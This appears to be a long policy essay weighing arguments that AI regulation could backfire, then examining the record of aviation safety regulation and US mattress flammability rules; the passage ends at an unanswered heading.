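An official who wants to keep the job will refuse approval too often. Suppose a medicine would save 50 lives a year but has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. On average, approving it would cause 10 deaths and save 50 lives in the first year alone. If the medicine proves lethal, newspapers will name the official who approved it. If the official refuses, 50 patients a year will die of their disease, and hardly anyone will connect their deaths with the refusal.

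Broughel's real example is golden rice, a crop that scientists modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He cites estimates that regulatory setbacks delayed it by as much as ten years, and he believes the delay led to countless deaths. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, writes that "saying no" has hidden costs, including lost products, higher prices and slower growth. He adds that people learn how to improve a technology by trying it, so a ban also delays that learning.

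This mechanism makes regulators too cautious, which someone worried mainly about extinction might welcome. But officials aren't always cautious. Salib notes that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI soon after taking office, and that Vice President Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The bias towards caution depends on visible victims, and there are none before the first AI catastrophe. Meanwhile, companies and their investors can tell politicians exactly what a delay would cost them.

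### Rules that outlive their purpose

Governments add new rules more readily than they repeal old ones, and Broughel warns that the resulting complexity favours large firms. If ten rules each require one full-time employee, compliance takes up a tenth of the staff at a company of 100 people but a thousandth at a company of 10,000. Repeal is difficult partly because firms that have paid to comply don't want newcomers exempted, and because an official who scraps a rule will get the blame if an accident follows.

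The American deregulation of the late 1970s and early 1980s is the best counterexample to Stigler's theory. The government removed many controls on airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, including barriers Stigler had used as evidence, and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board. Carrigan and Coglianese also note that this was hard to reconcile with the theory.

Broughel suggests sunset clauses, under which a licensing system would end unless there was strong evidence that it was succeeding. But an industry could then get rid of a good rule by blocking its renewal. A rule meant to prevent extinction would be especially vulnerable, because nobody could show that it had worked.

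### Why AI might be a harder case

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that governments will handle existential risk especially badly, because most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm live outside any one country's borders or will be alive after its current leaders have left office. He cites public debt and climate change as evidence that governments neglect such people. He adds that governments want military AI, and that rules for private companies won't stop governments from building it. He therefore expects regulation to slow AI overall while shifting it towards its most dangerous uses, and compares this with governments that built nuclear weapons while restricting civilian nuclear power.

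One reader, David Mathers, replied that governments can fund military AI whether or not they regulate companies. He added that because companies do much of the basic research, slowing them down would slow military projects too.

In the debate on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, another reader asked why anyone should trust firms that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that even a retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because buyers would pay less for the farm, while an elected official near the end of a term has no such asset to sell. The argument is sound for the farm, but a company's share price still leaves out the harm to outsiders.

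Tabarrok also believes that successful campaigns for regulation can backfire. His main example is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve a project. Environmentalists of the 1970s got the law they wanted, and in his view it now obstructs clean energy. He says that oil and gas projects and highways have exemptions that solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail lack. Paperwork also hurts a start-up more than it hurts Shell. Tabarrok expects a system of permits for AI models to backfire in the same way.

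*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes four ways in which rules could make a catastrophe more likely:

- **Diverted safety staff.** Alice, who works on safety at an AI company, suspects that a new model has dangerous capabilities nobody has found. The regulator objects only that it is worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. The rules are older than the technique that worries Alice, but her manager orders her to satisfy the regulator or lose her job.
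- **Favour for established firms.** A small group wants computing power for a harmless study of how models work inside. The regulator refuses, while it approves huge requests from leading AI companies and defence contractors, whose applications fit its forms.
- **Research abroad.** A frightened United States shuts its AI laboratories, and some researchers move to India and Australia. Within one to four years the same danger returns, in countries that care less about safety.
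- **Power in a few companies.** A licensing law bans powerful models that anyone can download and modify. Customers then have to buy from a few large companies, which end up producing more than half of everything manufactured in the United States.

These stories are invented, and some contradict each other. American AI companies disappear in one and take over the economy in another, so the same rule could hardly cause both. The first story is the most plausible because it requires only an outdated rule and a manager facing a deadline. Its nearest real parallel is the institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on human subjects and that critics accuse of concentrating on paperwork. Companies might also avoid recertification by passing off a dangerous new model as a slightly improved old one. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts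 this and cites the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a precedent.

Broughel adds that a ban might hold back responsible developers and give malicious ones the lead. He compares prevention (rules imposed in advance) with resilience (relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens). Of his eight scenarios for advanced AI, four favour resilience and none clearly favours prevention, so he makes resilience the default. But in two of those four, advanced AI is either impossible or harmless, and in the other two no policy can achieve its aim. He leaves the choice open in all four scenarios where AI is dangerous and a policy could work, so his count offers little guidance on what to do if the danger is real.

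Broughel also warns against Pascal's mugging, the argument that any sacrifice is justified if it reduces even a tiny chance of human extinction. He wants evidence that the danger exists and that the proposed rule would reduce it. But he accepts strict controls where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He therefore disagrees with many supporters of AI rules mainly about how likely a catastrophe is.

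### Bad by default, or bad every time?

A commenter called tlevin objected that Tabarrok had shown only that governments regulate badly by default, not that campaigning for a particular, carefully designed rule does harm. Tabarrok answered that NEPA's supporters had also asked for specific powers, and that frightening people about AI lends support to bad rules as well as good ones.

The commenter then questioned Tabarrok's choice of reference class. NEPA is one case, but others include the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer), which tlevin considered successes. To predict that AI rules will fail, Tabarrok would have to show that cases like NEPA are more common than the successes or more like AI.

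The rules in those examples differ in design. A ban on leaded petrol covers one substance, which an inspector can measure in a sample of fuel. NEPA requires a separate study for each project, and opponents can sue over whether the study was thorough enough, which creates many opportunities for delay. Reviewing every AI model case by case would be more like NEPA, while a fixed limit would be more like the ban on lead. But nobody can measure a model's chance of causing extinction, so a fixed limit would need a proxy, such as the computing power used in training. Broughel saw little evidence that more computing power means more danger.

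Some supporters of regulation accept much of the critics' case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed in the same debate that regulation often goes wrong but thought the world would be in greater danger without it. He compared regulation to risky surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. In the race model, publishing capabilities could raise or lower the danger. Kokotajlo also said that firms would find it harder to capture a simple pause than a complicated set of tests.

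The AI researcher Richard Ngo feared that strong controls could lead to totalitarianism or leave AI to governments that are worse than companies at keeping it under human control. People who agree about these dangers may still disagree about the controls if they estimate the risk from AI differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the controls would halve the risk from AI but add a 5% risk of permanent tyranny. Someone who puts the AI risk at 80% would expect the total risk to fall to about 45%. Someone who puts it at 10% would expect no improvement, because the added risk would cancel the reduction.

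Another reply is that some AI rules will come whatever safety advocates do, so the choice is between better and worse ones. A commenter called Mjreard gave the example of German investment in solar research in the early 2000s. Its supporters improved a national energy policy that was bad in other ways, without having to back the bad parts. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* favors an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but considers lighter rules because they may be easier to pass in the meantime.

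Salib makes this case about actual bills, although he is sceptical of AI regulation in general. Critics complained that RAISE used vague terms, relied on an overstretched state attorney general and might burden small firms. He replied that the first two complaints apply to almost any law and that the bill exempted small developers. He expected a worse law or none at all if it failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but New York finalised RAISE, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Salib's argument is strong when a bill is ready for a vote, but weaker as a reason to start a campaign, because the campaign may produce rules its organisers never wanted.

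### Which failures would make AI more dangerous?

Some of these mechanisms would make regulation expensive or useless without adding to the danger. The table lists each mechanism's usual result and, separately, when it could make a catastrophe more likely.

| Mechanism | Usual result | When it could increase the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Capture that keeps out rivals | High cost | A few companies become too powerful for anyone to restrain |
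| Capture that softens inspection | No effect on safety | People trust an approval that means little |
| Lack of knowledge | High cost and no effect on safety | Compliance takes safety staff away from the real hazard |
| Blame for visible accidents | High cost | The rule blocks a product that would have reduced another risk |
| Accumulation of rules | High cost | Old rules forbid newer and safer methods |
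| Neglect of foreign and future people | No effect on safety | Rules restrain careful companies but exempt armies |
| Research moving abroad | High cost | The new host countries take less care |

The critics' strongest evidence shows that regulation can make people pay more or go without something useful, as in the cases of Stigler's airlines and truckers, the small banks and golden rice. Most of the arguments that regulating AI would increase the danger rely on hypothetical scenarios. If Tabarrok is right, NEPA is a partial real-world example, because a law meant to protect the environment now delays projects that would help it.

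Barriers to new firms are hard to classify as harmful or helpful. In most cases of the race model, fewer competitors meant a lower chance of disaster, so a captured regulator that protected three large companies might accidentally make the race safer. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* mocks this reasoning through a character who agrees that coordination is always easier when only a few people have power. A reader who mainly fears a rushed and careless launch might accept barriers that concentrate power in this way, but one who mainly fears permanent tyranny should not.

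## Aviation safety rules and their part in the fall in crashes

Supporters of AI regulation often cite airline travel as a case where regulation worked. Governments regulate almost every part of it, from seat strength to pilots' working hours, and it has become extremely safe. But airlines also acquired better engines and navigation over the decades when flying was becoming safer, and they had their own reasons to avoid crashes, so the rules may explain only part of the improvement.

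### How the rules arose

Until 1926 the United States had no federal safety rules for civil flying. The Air Commerce Act of that year required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules and maintain navigation aids along the main routes. Industry leaders wanted the law because they believed that aviation could not grow while the public thought flying was dangerous. A careful airline couldn't solve this problem alone, since one operator's crash frightened passengers away from all of them. The companies also stood to benefit financially, because taxpayers would pay for the navigation aids.

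On 30 June 1956, two airliners that had left Los Angeles a few minutes apart collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Controllers did not keep aircraft apart in that airspace, so pilots had to see and avoid each other. Congress paid for more radar, but in the spring of 1958 two collisions between airliners and military jets killed about 60 more people. The Federal Aviation Act, passed that August, gave a single agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), control of civil and military traffic and the power to write safety rules.

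In 1944, 52 countries signed a treaty in Chicago that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that now has 193 members. ICAO sets common international standards for pilot licences, aircraft design and accident investigation. It also audits national regulators, and in July 2026 it reported an average score of 69%. Regulators were weakest at fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. ICAO can't fine a country or ground its airlines. The main pressure to improve comes from large markets such as the United States and the European Union, which both restrict airlines from countries whose safety oversight they consider inadequate.

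### How an aircraft gets approved

A company that designs a new airliner needs a type certificate, a form of pre-market approval. The company and the FAA first agree which rules apply to the design and how the company will show that it meets each one. Engineers then submit calculations, laboratory results and flight tests. Some rules are performance standards. For example, a full load of passengers must be able to leave the cabin within 90 seconds using half the exits. After approving the design, the FAA approves the factory and certifies each aircraft. If a fault appears later, the agency can order every owner to repair it.

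The best-known rule concerns failures that would probably destroy the aircraft. Each such failure must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from a rough calculation:

- Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours.
- Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours.
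- Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it.
- To keep the total at one per 10 million hours, each of the 100 could happen only once per billion hours.

No company can test a design for a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years. Instead, engineers list the ways each function could fail, judge how serious each failure would be and use the failure rates of the parts to calculate how often it would happen.

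Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers and can fly safely with either. Each fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once per 10 billion hours, which meets the target of no more than once per billion. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both computers, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the aircraft will lose both about once per 100 million hours, ten times more often than the target allows. Designers therefore give backup systems separate wiring and power, and the rules forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability.

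Software needs a different approach from hardware because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. Under the industry standard DO-178, developers trace the code back to written requirements and test it against them. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under this standard. But software can follow its requirements and still cause a crash if the requirements are wrong, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

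### Licences, near misses and investigations

Regulators also license the people who fly and repair aircraft. Airline pilots have to pass medical examinations and regular tests in a simulator, and a qualified mechanic has to sign off repairs. These rules can be expensive without much evidence behind them. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009, the United States raised the minimum flight hours for most new airline co-pilots from 250 to 1,500, although both pilots in that crash already had more than 1,500.

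Another crash led to the system for reporting near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential system to share such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before publishing anything. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

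The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, since 1975. This lets investigators blame the FAA, but the board can only recommend changes. The FAA sometimes has good reasons to refuse. The NTSB wanted small children to have their own restraints on aircraft, but in 2005 the FAA declined to require them because it expected the cost of an extra ticket to lead some families to drive instead, which is more dangerous.

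Countries do not always carry out their duty to investigate. The airline industry's trade body, IATA (2026), found that only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met the treaty's requirements. The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa.

### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will be killed. His worldwide figures, from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, work out at these rates:

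| Period | Passenger deaths per billion boardings (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 2,860 |
| 1978–1987 | 1,330 |
| 1988–1997 | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 370 |
| 2008–2017 | 127 |
| 2018–2022 | 73 |

In the last period, one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings. The risk had fallen to about a thirty-ninth of its original level, roughly halving every decade. It has kept falling even though the easiest problems have presumably been fixed.

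The latest official figures are close to those for Barnett's last period. In 2025, according to ICAO, airlines carried about 5 billion passengers and had 85 accidents, of which 4 were fatal. These killed 387 people, or 78 per billion passengers (about one per 12.8 million). A single crash caused 260 of the deaths. Crashes like this make annual totals vary widely, and ICAO (2025) recorded 72 deaths in 2023 but 296 in 2024. IATA uses different definitions and counts 8 fatal accidents in 2025, but its five-year averages also improved, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

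### The claim of a 1,000-fold improvement

Some papers on AI regulation use a much larger figure. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) write that safety rules contributed to an "over 1,000-fold improvement". They compare a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash per departure in the United States and Canada in 1959 with a 1 in 29 million chance in the United States or European Union in recent years. This is a 1,160-fold difference, so their arithmetic is correct.

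The 1959 crash rate is a poor starting point for comparison. American airlines had begun flying jets only in late 1958, and the figure probably covers jets alone, because the usual manufacturers' statistics do. With so few flights, one crash more or less would change the rate a lot. For instance, if airlines made 100,000 jet flights in a year, four fatal crashes would give a rate of 1 in 25,000 and two would give 1 in 50,000.

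Most of the claimed improvement also happened very early. Reason's *Safe Passage* (1990) reports a study by Barnett and Mary Higgins which found that passengers on American airlines had a 1 in 2.3 million chance of being killed per flight from 1967 to 1976. That is a 92-fold improvement on the starting figure of 1 in 25,000, which leaves less than a 13-fold improvement for the following decades. The comparison is rough because some passengers survive fatal crashes, but that can't account for most of a 92-fold difference.

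Regulation could still have had a large effect, since the FAA existed throughout. But the FAA's guidance on system failures, one of the rules that Eguiluz and colleagues credit, dates from the 1980s, too late to have caused most of the improvement. Barnett's 39-fold figure is more reliable because each of his periods covers several years of worldwide traffic.

The choice of safety measure also matters. Barnett notes in *Measure for Measure* that experts have used measures including fatal accidents per departure, destroyed aircraft per departure and deaths per passenger mile. A crash that kills one of 200 passengers counts as much as one that kills all 200 if the measure is fatal accidents, but far less if it is deaths per boarding.

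### How much of this did regulation do?

Barnett's 2020 paper does not explain why flying became safer, according to MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*. He later suggested some reasons, including technology and training as well as the work of the FAA and the NTSB.

Jet engines made flying much safer because they failed far less often than the big piston engines of the 1950s and let planes fly above much of the bad weather. Regulators did not invent jet engines, but they gave manufacturers a reason to keep improving them. From 1985 the FAA let airliners with two engines fly farther from the nearest airport if their engines rarely failed. For routes up to three hours from an airport, the limit became about two engine shutdowns per 100,000 hours. Airlines could then cross oceans with two engines instead of three or four, which saved fuel.

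Navigation also improved through both invention and regulation. In the late 1960s, a private company developed a device that warned pilots when they were about to fly into the ground. After the 1974 crash in Virginia, the FAA required it on large airliners, and crashes of this kind became much rarer among American airlines. Congress also required collision warning devices after an airliner and a small aircraft collided over a Los Angeles suburb in 1986. Both devices would have saved lives without any law, but probably fewer, because airlines that didn't want to pay for them could have delayed installing them.

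Airlines have commercial reasons to avoid crashes, but these may be weaker than most people think. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that an airline's shares lost only about 1% of their value on average after a fatal crash. For an airline worth $5 billion, that would be $50 million. If 150 people died and each life were valued at $10 million, the loss to society would be $1.5 billion, or thirty times as much. Insurers pay most of the compensation, although they can raise the airline's premiums afterwards or refuse to cover it.

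Voluntary cooperation has probably helped too. In the late 1990s the FAA set a goal of cutting the death rate on American airlines by 80% by 2007. A joint team from government and industry chose the most promising improvements, and airlines adopted many of them without waiting for a rule. Barnett's slides for NEXTOR (2019), a university aviation research group, show that the risk of death per boarding fell by 98%, from 1 in 2.2 million in 1994–1996 to 1 in 127.2 million in 2007–2015. But the starting years were unusually bad. Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, so some of the fall would have happened anyway.

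IATA requires its members to pass an industry safety audit. In 2025, airlines that had passed it had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may have made those airlines safer, but airlines that are already safe also find it easier to pass.

Differences between countries provide better evidence for regulation. Passengers in the most dangerous group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in 2018–2022 as those in the safest group, according to MIT News. Technology alone can't explain this gap, because airlines all over the world buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers. Barnett compares countries because national governments decide the important safety rules. China's safety record improved sharply after a series of crashes and a reform of its regulator, and it is now in the safest group. But richer countries also have better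 airports, newer aircraft and more money for training, so regulation can't explain the whole difference either.

The evidence suggests that safety rules helped reduce crashes, but the size of their effect has not been measured. Regulators seem to have helped most by making every airline adopt safety improvements that the best airlines or manufacturers had already developed.

### What happened when Congress deregulated fares

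In 1978 Congress began to remove federal control over airline fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in place. Many people feared that airlines forced to compete on price would spend less on maintenance and training. The worked example of two competing firms also suggests that they would.

Reason reports that Barnett and Higgins found the risk for passengers on American airlines fell from 1 in 2.3 million in 1967–1976 to 1 in 10.6 million in 1977–1986. That was more than a fourfold improvement, while Barnett's estimate of the worldwide risk roughly halved over nearly the same period. Cheaper fares may also have saved lives on the roads, because some people flew instead of driving.

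Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) also found this link, mainly among smaller carriers. In a 1992 review, *Fear of Flying?*, Rose nevertheless found no evidence that deregulation had made flying more dangerous overall. Barnett and Higgins thought airlines that entered the market after 1978 had a worse safety record than established ones, but Kanafani and Keeler (1989) found no significant difference.

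Critics of regulation can fairly cite US airline deregulation as evidence against controls on prices and entry, which had kept fares high without making flying safer. It is much weaker evidence about safety rules. Congress kept those, so we can't tell whether they stopped airlines from competing by cutting safety or whether the airlines would have been careful anyway.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. This practice has a long history and draws on people who know the design well, but their salaries are paid by the company whose work they check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe such arrangements in *Frontier AI Auditing* as companies "checking their own homework".

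The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds, so the company didn't classify the failure as catastrophic, and the ban on catastrophic single failures didn't apply. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

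Regulation of the Boeing 737 MAX failed in several ways. Boeing made MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, more powerful during development without giving the FAA a full updated analysis. It also had a financial reason to play down the change, because it had promised airlines that 737 pilots wouldn't need expensive simulator training. The FAA approved the MAX as a modified version of a 1960s design, which exempted parts of it from newer rules. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the aircraft keep flying. After the second crash, other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did.

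The market didn't prevent the crashes either. Boeing had a strong financial incentive to avoid them, since they cost it more than $20 billion, but its managers evidently did not expect such a loss.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who work on its behalf, penalises companies that put pressure on those employees, and makes manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died, but the NTSB criticised both Boeing's supervision of its factory and the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

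### The 2025 collision at Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In its statement of the probable cause, the NTSB said the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review the route regularly and not acted on recommendations to reduce the danger.

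NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the FAA missed warning signs before the collision. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners, and local controllers had warned it about the area. Airline pilots' charts didn't show the helicopter routes, and the Army had failed to notice that its helicopters regularly flew above their permitted height. On the night of the collision, a heavy workload made it harder for controllers to spot the danger, and the two crews were on different radio frequencies. The board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them for the FAA.

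The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so in this case it was supposed to be checking its own work. The separate investigator, the NTSB, was the part of the system that worked best. Long before it finished its inquiry, it published *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* to urge immediate action on the route, and the FAA has since taken steps to keep helicopters and airliners apart near the airport.

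A better warning device, ADS-B In, already existed, but it wasn't required. It shows pilots the positions of other aircraft, whereas the ADS-B Out that most aircraft in busy airspace must carry only broadcasts their own. The NTSB calculated that ADS-B In could have given the airline crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* notes that the board had recommended since 2008 that the equipment be required. The FAA had not done so, though some airlines installed it voluntarily. The helicopter was flying with its ADS-B Out switched off, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

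Congress has been slow as well. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to require ADS-B In, but it failed in the House by one vote in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support because of the cost and possible security risks. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that the House passed its own version in April, by 396 votes to 10. On 17 November the leaders of both chambers' transport committees announced an agreement on the rules for civil aircraft, but AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* says they had not settled the rules for military aircraft. They also had no text for the combined bill when they announced the deal, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*.

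### The cost to small private aircraft

Critics of aviation rules have their best case in small private aircraft. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 general aviation aircraft in 1978, about 2,000 in 1985 and 928 in 1994. Many piston aircraft on sale today, such as the Cessna 172, have airframes and engines descended from designs of the 1950s and 1960s.

Certification probably explains the old designs better than the collapse in sales. Approving a new design costs about the same however many aircraft the company sells. If approval costs $50 million, it adds $5,000 to the price of each aircraft when the company sells 10,000, but $250,000 when it sells 200. A manufacturer with few customers will therefore keep selling an already approved design. But certification rules did not become dramatically stricter between 1978 and 1985, so they can't easily explain why sales fell by almost 90%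 in those years.

Lawsuits are a better explanation. The industry said its liability costs rose from about $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1985, or from about $1,300 to $100,000 per aircraft shipped. Manufacturers could face claims over aircraft they had sold decades earlier, and Cessna stopped making small piston aircraft in 1986. Demand also fell because of a recession, higher fuel prices and plentiful used aircraft.

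The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old but didn't change the certification rules, so it allows a test of how much lawsuits mattered. Cessna resumed production, and American shipments tripled to about 2,800 in 2000. Lawsuits had clearly caused some of the earlier decline in sales. But sales remained far below their 1978 level, so lower demand and the cost of certification probably mattered too.

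*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared aircraft whose manufacturers the Act had shielded from lawsuits with aircraft whose manufacturers could still be sued. Surprisingly, the end of liability was associated with a fall of about 14% in the probability of an accident. Owners seem to have taken more care once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, for example by making fewer night flights. This is the reverse of risk offsetting, and it weakens the case for replacing regulation with lawsuits.

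Leaded fuel shows how approval rules can keep a harmful product in use. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996, but most small piston aircraft still use fuel that contains lead. The lead prevents uncontrolled combustion in high-performance engines, and an owner can't legally switch to a new fuel until it is approved for the engine and airframe. One company began seeking approval for an unleaded replacement around 2010 and received it for the whole piston fleet only in 2022. The FAA and the industry now aim to eliminate leaded fuel by the end of 2030. Part of the delay was technical, and some owners have since reported that the new fuel damaged paint and seals. Arguably, the government should have regulated the new fuel less and set a firm deadline for banning the old one, which might have encouraged companies to find a replacement sooner.

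Amateur-built aircraft don't need a type certificate, so their owners could install modern electronic displays and ignition systems years before owners of factory-built aircraft could. They are also more dangerous. In a 2012 study, the NTSB found that they made up nearly 10% of the American general aviation fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents. Some of the difference comes from amateur construction and from pilots who are unfamiliar with an unusual aircraft, so the lack of certification doesn't explain all of it.

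The FAA has since loosened its rules. In 2017 it replaced many prescriptive standards for small aircraft with performance standards, and let manufacturers meet them using methods that industry committees had agreed on. In 2025 it widened the category of light-sport aircraft, which manufacturers can sell without a full type certificate. It replaced the 1,320-pound weight limit with a limit based on the slowest speed at which the wings can keep the aircraft in the air, and allowed designs with four seats. The new rules for manufacturers took effect in July 2026, too recently for accident figures to show whether the looser rules cause more deaths.

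## Product flammability rules: mattresses, sofas and children's sleepwear

Airline passengers hear about crashes, but mattress buyers learn almost nothing about how a mattress would burn. Two mattresses can look and feel the same even if one would set the whole bedroom alight within minutes and the other would barely burn. A manufacturer that spends an extra $15 per bed on fire protection will therefore find it hard to charge more for it, and may lose sales to a cheaper rival.

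Mattress fires also harm people who didn't choose the mattress. In its *Final Rule* (2006), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that children under 15 accounted for 27% of the deaths that safer mattresses might prevent. It attributed about two-thirds of all mattress-fire deaths to fires that reached flashover, when everything in a room ignites at once. Such fires caused nearly all the deaths outside the room where the fire began, and in a block of flats some of those victims may be neighbours.

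In the earlier race between two firms, the careful firm reached the market late. Fire protection for a mattress, by contrast, causes hardly any delay and costs a few dollars, but buyers can't tell whether a mattress has it, so they don't reward firms that add it. A trustworthy label might solve much of this problem without a mandate, though buyers would still have little reason to pay for their neighbours' safety.

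Regulators can't test every product in a real house fire, so they rely on proxy tests. American flammability rules have used very different tests. One was followed by a large fall in deaths, while another brought harmful chemicals into many homes with little apparent gain in fire safety.

### Cigarettes on a mattress

The US government issued its first national mattress standard in 1972 to prevent fires started by dropped cigarettes. To test a mattress, a technician places lit cigarettes on the bare surface and between sheets laid on it. The mattress fails if charring spreads two inches or more from a cigarette.

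Linneman (1979), in *A Case Study of the Impacts of Consumer Safety Regulation*, estimated that the standard produced safety benefits worth $1 million to $106 million, depending heavily on his assumptions, at a cost of at least $5 million to $66 million. The benefit per dollar of cost could therefore be anywhere from less than two cents to about $21, so we can't tell from these estimates whether the rule was worth having.

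Linneman found much stronger evidence that the standard moved wealth from small mattress makers to large ones. A likely reason is that testing, like aircraft certification, has a fixed cost per design. For a later mattress rule, CPSC estimated that testing would cost about $1,650 per design and assumed that a manufacturer would have about 20 designs, for a total of about $33,000. That is about 80 cents per mattress for a factory that makes 40,000 a year, but $33 for one that makes 1,000. The transfer fits Peltzman's view that a safety rule can favour large firms, although it doesn't show that large firms sought the rule for that reason.

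Mattress fires started by smoking still killed about 180 people a year in 1999–2002, when most mattresses in use had passed the cigarette test. More people might have died without the test. But bedclothes usually catch fire before the mattress does, and a mattress that resists a cigarette can still burn fiercely once the sheets are on fire.

### The burn test of 2007

In 1999 the mattress makers' trade association began working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, on a test for fires started by candles, lighters and other open flames. NIST's *Eliminating deaths from flaming bed fires (2000s)* describes how researchers burned sets of sheets, blankets and pillows and measured where the flames heated the bed most. They then built a pair of gas burners that could reproduce such a fire the same way every time.

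The researchers also measured how much heat it takes to ignite other things in a bedroom. A fire releasing 1,000 kilowatts of heat can bring a modest bedroom to flashover. An ordinary twin mattress reached about 2,000 kilowatts and a king-size one about 4,000. Below 400 kilowatts, flashover became much less likely.

CPSC's rule took effect on 1 July 2007. In the 30-minute test, burners heat the top of a mattress for 70 seconds and the side for 50, and the mattress then burns freely for the remaining time. It may never release heat faster than 200 kilowatts. In the first ten minutes it may release no more than 15 megajoules in total, an average of 25 kilowatts. This second limit gives people time to wake up and get out.

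The rule is a performance standard. Most makers planned to meet it by replacing some of the ordinary padding with a layer of fire-resistant fibre, which CPSC expected to add about $8 to the cost of a queen-size mattress and base. Before a company can sell a design, three samples must pass a burn test. But a small company can adopt a design that another firm has tested and needs only one sample of its own to pass, which reduces the kind of advantage Linneman found for large producers.

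Manufacturers may do just enough to pass a test. CPSC based its early forecasts of the rule's benefits on experimental mattresses with unusually strong barriers. The agency lowered its estimate after later work suggested mattresses that only just passed could let a room reach flashover sooner. In practice, manufacturers left a wide margin. According to NIST, the heat release rate of compliant mattresses typically peaks below 100 kilowatts, less than half the legal limit.

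The industry supported a national rule. California had introduced a similar test in 2005, and companies didn't want to face different requirements in different states.

### Did fewer people die?

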